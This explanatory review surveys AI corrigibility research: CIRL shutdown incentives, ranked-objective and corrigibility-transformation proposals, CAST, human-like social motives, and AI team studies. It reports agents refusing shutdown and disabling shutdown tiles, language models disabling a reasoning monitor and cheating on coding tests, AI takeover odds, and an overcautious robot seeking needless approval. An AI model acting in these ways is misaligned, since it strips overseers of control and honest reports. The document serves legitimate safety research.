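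One answer is that an agent no longer needs correcting once it has learned what people want, but this holds only if it has learned the right thing. Neth (2025) points out in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* that an agent might not value learning, and that even one that does might not learn our actual preferences.

### An agent with a mistaken model

Carey (2017) shows in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* how a single programming error can remove a robot's incentive to obey. In his example, the robot chooses between a safe action worth 1 and a risky action that is equally likely to be worth 2 or −50, depending on a fact about the human's preferences that only the human knows. In 10% of cases, a programmer has typed a plus sign instead of a minus sign, so the robot values the risky action at either 2 or 54.

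The faulty robot is uncertain about the human's preferences and ready to learn about them. But it prefers the risky action whatever it learns, so it ignores an order to shut down. The fault coincides with the disastrous outcome 5% of the time, which lowers the average result by 2.5. Since no other outcome is worth more than 2, the human would be better off without the robot.

Hard-coding the robot to obey shutdown orders solves this version. The human asks for the safe action, shuts the robot down if it disobeys, and gets 0.9 on average. If the robot can take a route on which no order can reach it, however, the faulty robot takes that route. Carey tries two remedies:

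- A large reward for shutting down has the drawback that Soares and colleagues found: the robot shuts down even when it is working properly.
- Compensating the robot for whatever it would have earned by continuing works if avoiding the button costs it a little. It fails if the robot gains a little by avoiding the button, for instance by finding another use for the button's parts.

Milli and others proposed a trial period in which the robot follows every order. Afterwards, it trusts its own judgement only if it predicted those orders well. Carey replies that a robot might be unable to tell two actions apart. It would treat them as one action, predict every order correctly and pass the trial. It would then perform the wrong one forever, so if the right one was shutting down, it would never shut down.

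A partial reply, made in the discussion under *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile*, is that human error does little damage if the agent knows how people err. The danger is a wrong model of their errors, which an agent could guard against by considering several models at once. This would have helped Carey's robot, because if it had given the correct formula even a 10% chance, a shutdown order would have been strong evidence for that formula. A human who valued the action at 54 would almost never stop it. But the designers would have to include the correct formula among the candidates, and Carey doubts that anyone can build an agent that is uncertain about everything that could matter.

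Carey prefers a small shutdown module, simple enough for engineers to verify, that overrides the rest of the system even if the rest is badly wrong. He also wants the agent to have no incentive to remove the module and a slight incentive to keep it. He thinks such a system is feasible but does not build one.

### Five ranked objectives

*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) argues that uncertainty alone is not enough. "Non-Archimedean" here means that an agent can value one thing so highly that no amount of another makes up for losing it. Nayebi approximates such a ranking with ordinary numbers. His agent maximises a weighted sum of five scores, in descending order of weight:

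1. **Deference:** +1 for waiting for approval, −1 for acting without it or switching itself off.
2. **Switch access:** a penalty for changing the chance that the off switch works.
3. **Truthfulness:** +1 if everything it tells the human is true, −1 otherwise.
4. **Low impact:** a penalty for making a range of other goals easier or harder to reach.
5. **The task:** ordinary usefulness, with a fixed upper and lower limit.

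Suppose the weights are 73, 43, 42, 41 and 1, and the task score can range from −10 to 10. These numbers are invented but satisfy Nayebi's conditions. An agent that acts instead of waiting loses 2 × 73 = 146 on deference. It could gain at most 84 on truthfulness, 41 on impact and 20 on the task, or 145 in total. It therefore waits, even if it is certain the human is about to make a mistake. Carey's robot would also wait if it had these scores, because it is wrong only about the value of the task.

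Making the agent stronger or more knowledgeable doesn't change this result as long as the limit on the task score holds. If a stronger agent found a way to score 12 on the task, the possible gain would rise to 147 and the proof would no longer apply. So the limit has to hold for everything the agent could achieve, including things its designers never thought of.

Training would also have to learn the scores accurately. Nayebi proves that the chance of a violation in a single step grows at most in proportion to the errors in the learned scores and in the agent's planning. The heavy weights that protect deference also magnify errors in measuring it. With the weights above, an error of 0.001 in the deference score alone would raise Nayebi's upper bound on that chance to 89%. Weights of 2,000, 1,000, 800, 400 and 1 would lower the bound to about 6%.

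The guarantee is much weaker over many steps. Unless designers clip the rewards (cap their size), the proof requires a reward one step later to count for less than a third as much as a reward now. Few useful agents could discount future rewards that steeply. Even if each step's delay cuts a reward's value to 30%, the limit on the chance of a violation is about 73,000 times as high over ten steps as over one. The proof therefore provides little reassurance about such agents, though they wouldn't necessarily fail.

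An agent that earns its deference score by waiting will also ask permission for everything. *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile* describes a hypothetical household robot that checks with its owner before it picks up a mug, rinses a plate or touches a cushion. People who had to approve thousands of such requests would probably stop reading them. But Nayebi's proof that the design benefits people assumes a vigilant overseer, who refuses whenever the evidence suggests that the action would do more harm than switching the agent off.

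Nayebi would hard-wire the five scores into every agent that the original agent creates. If an attacker overwrites the scores, no general procedure can decide whether the resulting agent will ever misbehave, but testers can check its behaviour over a limited number of steps.

### A goal that treats refusal as free

*Corrigibility Transformation* (Hudson, 2026) starts with almost any goal and changes how the agent earns reward for pursuing it. Here, an update is any change to the agent's goal, including shutdown, that arrives through a channel its developers designated.

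The designer first lets the agent refuse updates freely, so it has no reason to spend effort on blocking them in other ways. The designer then scores each action by how well it would serve the original goal if the agent refused all updates. This score is the same whether or not the agent actually refuses, so a small bonus for accepting updates breaks the tie. The agent receives the whole reward when it chooses an action, before any consequences follow, and its objective includes nothing that happens afterward.

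Suppose an agent has to cross a tile that may trigger a shutdown, and a button off to one side disables the tile. With invented values and a bonus of 1, its options are:

| Plan | Value under the original goal | Value after the transformation |
|---|---|---|
| Go straight, refuse shutdown | 10 | 10 |
| Go straight, accept shutdown | 2 | 11 |
| Press the button first, refuse shutdown | 9 | 9 |
| Press the button first, accept shutdown | 9 | 10 |

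The original goal favours refusing. The transformed goal favours going straight and accepting, and the agent gains nothing by pressing the button.

Hudson proves that this works for any goal that does not place value on which goal the agent has. Until somebody requests an update, the agent also performs as well as it would have with the original goal. The second guarantee assumes that an action has the same effects regardless of which goal motivates it.

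More power does not by itself give the agent a reason to resist, because it already scores its actions as though it could resist without losing any value. But Hudson notes in a footnote that the agent has no strict reason to avoid blocking updates if it loses nothing by blocking them, so developers must ensure that disrupting their channels loses the agent at least a little value. In Carey's example of the reused parts, if dismantling the button raised the value of that plan from 9 to 10.5, the transformed agent would dismantle it, then accept any update that still arrived. A more powerful agent could probably find more such uses for the equipment its overseers depend on.

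Training would have to produce an agent that maximizes only its immediate score, along with an accurate predictor of how well each action would turn out if the agent refused updates, even as the agent learns to accept them. Hudson thinks networks may be short-sighted by default and that long-term goals would need extra training to appear, but says nobody can be certain. To stop the agent from building uncorrectable successors, designers would also need to know which actions create them, and Hudson leaves a full definition of those actions to later work.

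Hudson tested the idea in a grid world much like the example, with a legitimate shutdown tile and an illegitimate one. The training was run 64 times for each of five designs. When the legitimate tile was active, agents with the transformed goal accepted shutdown in 89% to 92% of runs, which is about the maximum possible because the tile sent a signal only 90% of the time. No other design exceeded 10%. Agents that could not refuse shutdown learned to disable the legitimate tile beforehand in 63% to 80% of runs, much as Carey would predict.

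The advantage was smaller in another grid world, where agents gathered fruit and picking some of it triggered a change of goal. Giving agents a large reward for each goal change worked nearly as well, although those agents sometimes passed over good fruit to trigger one.

Hudson also gave three language models coding tasks that they could pass only by cheating. The models were told that a monitor would read their reasoning and shut them down before they could submit any code if it found a plan to cheat. When the prompt gave passing the tests as the goal and mentioned that the model could disable the monitor, the models disabled it 73% of the time. When the prompt gave the transformed version of the goal, they disabled it 1% of the time. They still tried to cheat in 92% of cases, and the monitor caught nearly all of these attempts.

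The effect is large, but it comes from an instruction, as did the deference of Barkett's junior models. It mainly shows that the models could understand the transformed goal and act on it. Hudson expects training to instil the goal more robustly but has not yet tested this on language models. In these experiments, no agent became more powerful after training.

### Correctability as the only goal

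Nayebi and Hudson both leave the agent with an ordinary task and try to stop that task from interfering with correction. *Corrigibility as a Singular Target* (Potham and Harms, 2025) proposes removing the competing goal. The model's only aim would be to empower a designated person, the principal, to understand, guide and correct it. It would do useful work because the principal asked for it.

Harms had argued for this in an earlier series of posts. *0. CAST*, which introduces the series, warns against training correctability as one desirable property among many. A model that also has the goal of curing cancer has the same reason to resist shutdown as the stamp-collecting agent, and that reason may outweigh its correctability. A model with no other goal would protect itself only to remain useful to its principal, and would stop when the principal ordered it to shut down.

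Potham and Harms illustrate the aim with short stories. In one, the principal tells the agent to throw away all the food in the pantry, and the agent gives the unexpired cans to a food bank. They count this as a failure because the agent is pursuing something other than the principal's control. Refusing to write a pamphlet denying the Holocaust would also be a failure. An agent trained this way would be as good or as bad as its principal, so Potham and Harms want rules about who may act as a principal, along with technical limits that block some harmful actions whatever the principal commands. These limits would have to come from outside the agent's goal for correctability to remain its only goal.

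Potham and Harms support the proposal with a hypothesis rather than a theorem. They suggest that correctability reinforces itself, because a nearly correctable model would help its principal find and fix its remaining flaws, and so become more correctable. Small training errors would then be recoverable. But a model with a small flaw in its values might not help to fix it. For example, a model that had learned to value its principal's feeling of control, rather than the control itself, would have a reason to hide the difference.

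Harms has since become more pessimistic about parts of the plan. He discarded his mathematical definition of the principal's power after noticing that an agent maximising it would have an incentive to ruin the world. He also came to think that the idea that a model would settle naturally into correctability makes the task look easier than it is. He still considers correctability the most promising target.

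If training gave the model exactly the intended goal, becoming stronger or more knowledgeable would give it no reason to stop deferring and would help it serve its principal. But the model would have to learn who the principal is and what counts as empowering them well enough to apply both in situations very unlike its training. If it learned either slightly wrong, more power would give it more ways to act on the error and to prevent anyone from correcting it.

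Potham and Harms report no experiments, but they propose training models with 7 billion to more than 70 billion parameters to see whether correctability survives as capability grows. They would also put the models in simulations where turning against the principal appears to benefit them. These simulations would come closer than any existing experiment to testing whether deference persists after a change in relative power, provided the models did not recognise them as tests.

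## Human-like social motives and large gaps in power

People often accept correction because they care about the person correcting them or what that person thinks of them. Some researchers hope to give AI systems similar social motives. But these motives have only operated among people, and no person can manage entirely without others. An advanced AI system might be far more powerful than anyone whose opinion it was meant to care about.

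### Agents with something to argue about

In 2024, Rachum and colleagues suggested that social pressures might make agents easier to correct. They were referring to future agents built on foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind chatbots, rather than the agents in their game of Chicken. Their hypothesis was about agents that, like people working on a problem together, must balance intrigues within the group against outside pressure to produce good results.

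It was neither a prediction that agents would submit to humans nor a working safety method. In *Can AI agents learn to be good?* (August 2024), Rachum wrote that nobody was applying this line of research to AI safety yet. Agents would first have to show much more advanced social behaviour, including an understanding of right and wrong, and researchers would then have to get them to use it on real tasks. He thinks it is worth trying because any set of moral rules seems to fail in some dilemma, whereas people form their idea of goodness largely through experience with other people.

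Rachum and David Manheim (2025), in *A Conservative Vision For AI Alignment*, gave this idea a political form. They draw on agonistic democracy, a school of thought that regards conflict as essential to democracy, and object to plans for AI that aim to eliminate disagreement. They prefer AI systems that disagree as people do, through argument, ritual and even deference, and that help communities maintain their norms.

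In a later post, Rachum and Manheim sketched how agents might come to respond to each other's pain. Whenever an agent's reward fell below some threshold, the program would add noise to the agent's neural network, making it perform worse, much as a person with a toothache does. Agents training alongside it would learn to expect this. Those cooperating with it would learn not to hurt it, while competitors might learn to hurt it on purpose. Rachum and Manheim call the scheme crude and a wild guess, and they report no experiments.

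The scheme gives an agent a reason to be considerate only while it needs its partner. Suppose, with invented numbers, that A's help is worth 5 to B when A is well and 1 when A is in pain, and that B could gain 3 by taking something A needs, which would leave A in pain. B would lose 4 to gain 3, so it leaves A alone. If B later learns to do most of the work itself, so that A's help is worth at most 2, B would lose at most 2 to gain 3 and so has a reason to take what A needs.

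A commenter under the first post argued that people tolerate deep disagreements largely because everyone depends on everyone else. Life outside society is so bad that people will put up with a lot to stay in it, and no individual can overpower everyone who enforces the rules. An advanced AI might be able to do both. Replying to a similar objection, a co-author agreed that present values would not survive the kind of runaway progress that many people imagine, and added that what sort of future to aim for was still an open question in the series. This leaves the objection unanswered, so any proposal to rely on social motives has to explain what would replace mutual dependence.

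### Teams in which nobody takes charge of safety

Testing the 2024 hypothesis directly would require agents with both personal and group interests, and no such test appears to have been published. The nearest evidence comes from teams of language models that share a goal. In *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared teams with single models on 12 tasks and found that the teams behaved less ethically. Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) investigated why in *Aligning AI Teams*.

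In one of their tasks, Claude models had to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treating a patient costs $4,000 and discharging one costs $500. The program was required to catch at least 95% of sepsis cases at an average cost of no more than $1,000 per patient. No program could do both, because 28 of the 100 test patients had sepsis. It would have to treat at least 27 of them, and the average would be $1,445 even if it treated no one without sepsis.

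In some runs, a single agent wrote the whole program. In others, a project manager divided the work among eight coders, all running on the same model. With Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the study, the sepsis detection rate was 59 percentage points lower for the team's program than for the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points for Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, and 5 points or less for two less capable models. On another task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview instead had the smallest gap, at 3 points, compared with 12 to 17 for the other models. An overseer therefore can't predict how a team will behave by testing the same model alone.

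Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility, known in psychology from bystanders who each leave it to someone else to help. Agents in teams were less likely to test the finished program, to notice that it was missing sick patients, or to fix the problem once they noticed it. Averaged over the five models, single agents did better than teams by 24 points, but the difference was only 4 points after the analysis accounted for whether any agent had tested the program, seen the harm and tried to fix it. In the news task, these behaviours explained much less of the gap.

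This analysis is correlational, but the researchers also ran a test in which the project manager made one coder the safety lead, with responsibility for the whole program and permission to change any file. That raised the share of sepsis cases caught by 26 percentage points on average, although the effect was uneven for two of the five models. When the manager also wrote a safety document for the team, the gain was 32 points and the most reliable. On consulting tasks, an ethics lead with authority over the rest of the team helped similarly, at least with Claude Opus 4.1.

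Telling every coder that they were personally responsible for safety did not close the gap. Neither did requiring coders to report concerns to the manager, or having agents review each other's work. A group chat helped with only some models.

These results complicate the 2024 hypothesis. Anyone who has worked in a large organisation would recognise what went wrong in these teams, so in that sense the agents were easy to interpret. But they were less safe than a single agent. Making agents behave more like people in groups may reproduce the failings of human groups as well as their virtues.

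The test is indirect, since the agents had no rivalries or interests of their own, and nobody tried to correct them or shut them down. If responsibility for stopping were spread across the agents in the same way, each might finish its own part and leave compliance to the others. A designated lead might prevent that, but its authority would come from a prompt, as it did for Barkett's senior models, and the overseer would depend on that one agent being correctable.

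### A pessimist and an optimist

In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, Steven Byrnes (2026) asks which human drives programmers should build into an AI's reward, and he is most interested in two. He has in mind a hypothetical system that learns much as a human brain does and could soon become powerful enough to disempower humanity.

Sympathy makes it rewarding to think that a friend is happy. Byrnes expects that sympathy alone would lead a powerful AI to force happiness on everyone, perhaps by strapping people to tables and putting them on heroin drips. The desire for approval makes it rewarding to think that someone the agent likes or admires thinks well of it. Byrnes expects this desire to add some respect for norms and for other people's wishes. It can also grow into pride, because just imagining the admired person's reaction starts to feel good.

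He was undecided for a long time about whether this would still work once the AI was far more powerful than people, and he wrote out both sides as a conversation between a pessimist and an optimist.

The pessimist thinks that approval restrains people mainly because others might catch them. When Byrnes is tempted to lie, he imagines somebody finding out and feels ashamed. A far more intelligent AI could devise lies that people had no realistic chance of discovering, so it wouldn't imagine being found out. An AI that wanted admiration could also get more of it by brainwashing people than by treating them well. On this view, approval produces cooperation among parties of similar power because they can catch and shame each other, and it stops working when one party no longer has to fear this.

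The optimist replies that people also try to impress judges who can't catch them. Someone might want to live up to Jesus or to a favourite cartoon character, and a cartoon character can't be manipulated into liking them. Byrnes's own honesty doesn't quite fit the pessimist's account either. He worries about being caught in a lie even by people who wouldn't much mind it, but annoying people in public hardly bothers him when he is confident that he's right. If he were mainly avoiding disapproval, annoying people should bother him more than being caught in such a lie. He concludes that he is protecting a picture of himself as honest and correct.

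That is a good reason to think that pride differs from fear of discovery. But it comes from one man's introspection, and he has always lived among people who could find him out. We can't learn from it whether his pride would have formed without them, or how long it would last if they could no longer find him out.

The pessimist argues that pride depends on occasional contact with real approval and a real chance of discovery. People do start behaving in strange or harmful ways when they are isolated or hold unchecked power over others. The optimist wonders whether this is just a feature of human brains that programmers could adjust in an AI.

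The pessimist doubts it, because of a dilemma about how long the AI should keep learning from people's judgements. Suppose programmers keep labelling its statements as honest or dishonest. New technology will eventually raise questions that they can't judge properly, and the AI will learn to say whatever gets labelled honest. If they stop labelling, its feelings about honesty will stay the same while its understanding of the world changes, until the old lessons no longer mean what they used to. Byrnes finds both options hard to accept, but leans towards continuing to update the AI, since people keep updating too.

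Byrnes thinks some human-like social motives can survive an extreme imbalance of power, but only if they develop in the right way. An AI that starts out wanting a person's approval will probably learn to seem honest before it learns to be honest, because the person reacts to how it seems. Byrnes would rather start from something the AI enjoys for its own sake. For example, an AI that hated confusion and loved understanding things might come to admire people who explain them clearly, and then take pride in doing the same. He is still unsure how this works in humans, and the AI system he has in mind doesn't exist.

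### Pride in what?

Even if Byrnes is right, an AI's pride could persist after a shift in power without making the AI correctable. An AI that took pride in its honesty could truthfully tell its overseer that it was going to refuse to shut down.

Byrnes wants an AI that tries to find out the truth about the dangers of advanced AI and tells people what it finds, however unwelcome, rather than one that defers to them. He considers correctability a worse and harder target. He argues that an agent seeking people's immediate approval will flatter them, and that one seeking their eventual approval may brainwash them. He also expects his AI to use foresight to preserve the values that matter to it. This would help keep it honest, but the stamp-collecting agent resists correction for the same reason, and Byrnes's AI would also try to preserve values that had come out slightly wrong.

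A commenter on the notes proposed relying on risk aversion instead, citing work by William MacAskill and Elliott Thornley on risk-averse AI. Suppose taking over the world is worth 10 to an AI, a failed rebellion is worth 0, and a modest guaranteed payment for cooperating is worth 9, because the AI cares little about having more than that. The AI would cooperate unless its chance of success were above 90%. If it valued the payment at only 0.01, it would rebel whenever its chance of success was above 0.1%.

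These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why caution could make a moderately strong AI much safer. The commenter thinks people could keep the odds in favour of cooperation even as AI systems become more capable. But the AI would still be cooperating because of the odds, and more power would improve its chances of succeeding without cooperating. Byrnes's optimist similarly argues that a ruthless AI that merely fears discovery would wait until it had a really good plan.

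### People who gave power back

Human history provides some evidence about unchecked power, but little of it distinguishes the effects of pride from those of fear. The optimist's example is Lee Kuan Yew, who had plenty of power, though not absolute, in Singapore for 30 years and, in Byrnes's opinion, stayed fairly sane and humble.

Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, considers the Roman dictator the closest historical parallel to a correctable AI. In an extreme emergency, the Senate could give one man full authority for up to six months, on condition that he preserved the constitution unchanged. Cincinnatus took the office in 458 BC, resolved a military crisis within sixteen days and resigned at once.

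Rost thinks the arrangement worked because the dictator had a limited advantage over other Romans, belonged to a community that expected him to step down, and would have damaged his reputation and career if he hadn't. Emergency powers tend to grow and persist when any of these conditions weakens. Rost cites the philosopher Giorgio Agamben, who describes this happening to governments over the twentieth century.

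Cincinnatus may have resigned out of pride, fear of the consequences of staying, or both, so his case fits the pessimist's account as well as the optimist's. Lee and Cincinnatus are also famous partly for how they behaved, which makes them a poor guide to how people with great power usually behave.

A deeper problem with using rulers as evidence is that every ruler has needed some of the people they ruled. Even a tyrant depends on soldiers, officials and farmers, and can fall if enough of them withdraw their support, much as a hyena's rank depends on its allies. The historical cases suggest that restraint becomes less dependable as the checks on a ruler weaken, but they all involve a much smaller gap in power than the one Byrnes and Rost have in mind.

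### Why a stronger agent might accept constraints

Rost examines a hypothetical superintelligent system that holds limited authority under human institutions. For such a system to accept constraints that it could overcome, he argues, at least one of three things seems to have to be true:

1. It sincerely values accepting them.
2. Its design makes them impossible to get around, however capable it is.
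3. It lacks the ability to get around them.

A lack of ability can't keep a system correctable when the system is assumed to be far more capable than its overseers. Rost notes that researchers are working on design constraints but have not demonstrated any that would hold at that level of capability. The remaining option is sincere values, but he points out that giving an AI the right values is the alignment problem itself.

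The approval that Byrnes's pessimist describes works only while the AI cannot deceive or brainwash people. The pride that the optimist describes could amount to sincerely valuing the constraints, but only if the AI took pride in accepting correction.

Rost also leaves open a fourth possibility, that a capable system might reason its way to accepting correction because human trust helps it govern well. The system would then accept correction only as long as it needed that trust and had no easier way to get it, so the same objection about mutual dependence applies. If it valued people's trust even when it had no use for it, it would be accepting correction because of its values, and someone would still have to explain how it acquired them.

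A large gap in ability would also make it harder for people to find out why a system was accepting their corrections. If a central bank explains its decisions badly, legislators can still question its leaders and replace them. Such checks are valuable partly because they fail separately. If three independent checks each miss a fault 20% of the time, all three miss it only 0.8% of the time. Rost argues that checks on a superintelligent system would tend to fail together, because each depends on the overseers' ability to judge what the system is doing. If they always failed together, all three would miss the fault 20% of the time.

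As a partial remedy, Rost suggests having several superintelligent systems with different objectives check each other. Mutual review did not reliably make Srinivasan and colleagues' teams of agents safer, but those agents were copies of one model with a shared goal. Rival systems might look harder for each other's faults, though they would also have a reason to invent some, as Ye and Steinhardt's misaligned agents did in false reports against their competitors.
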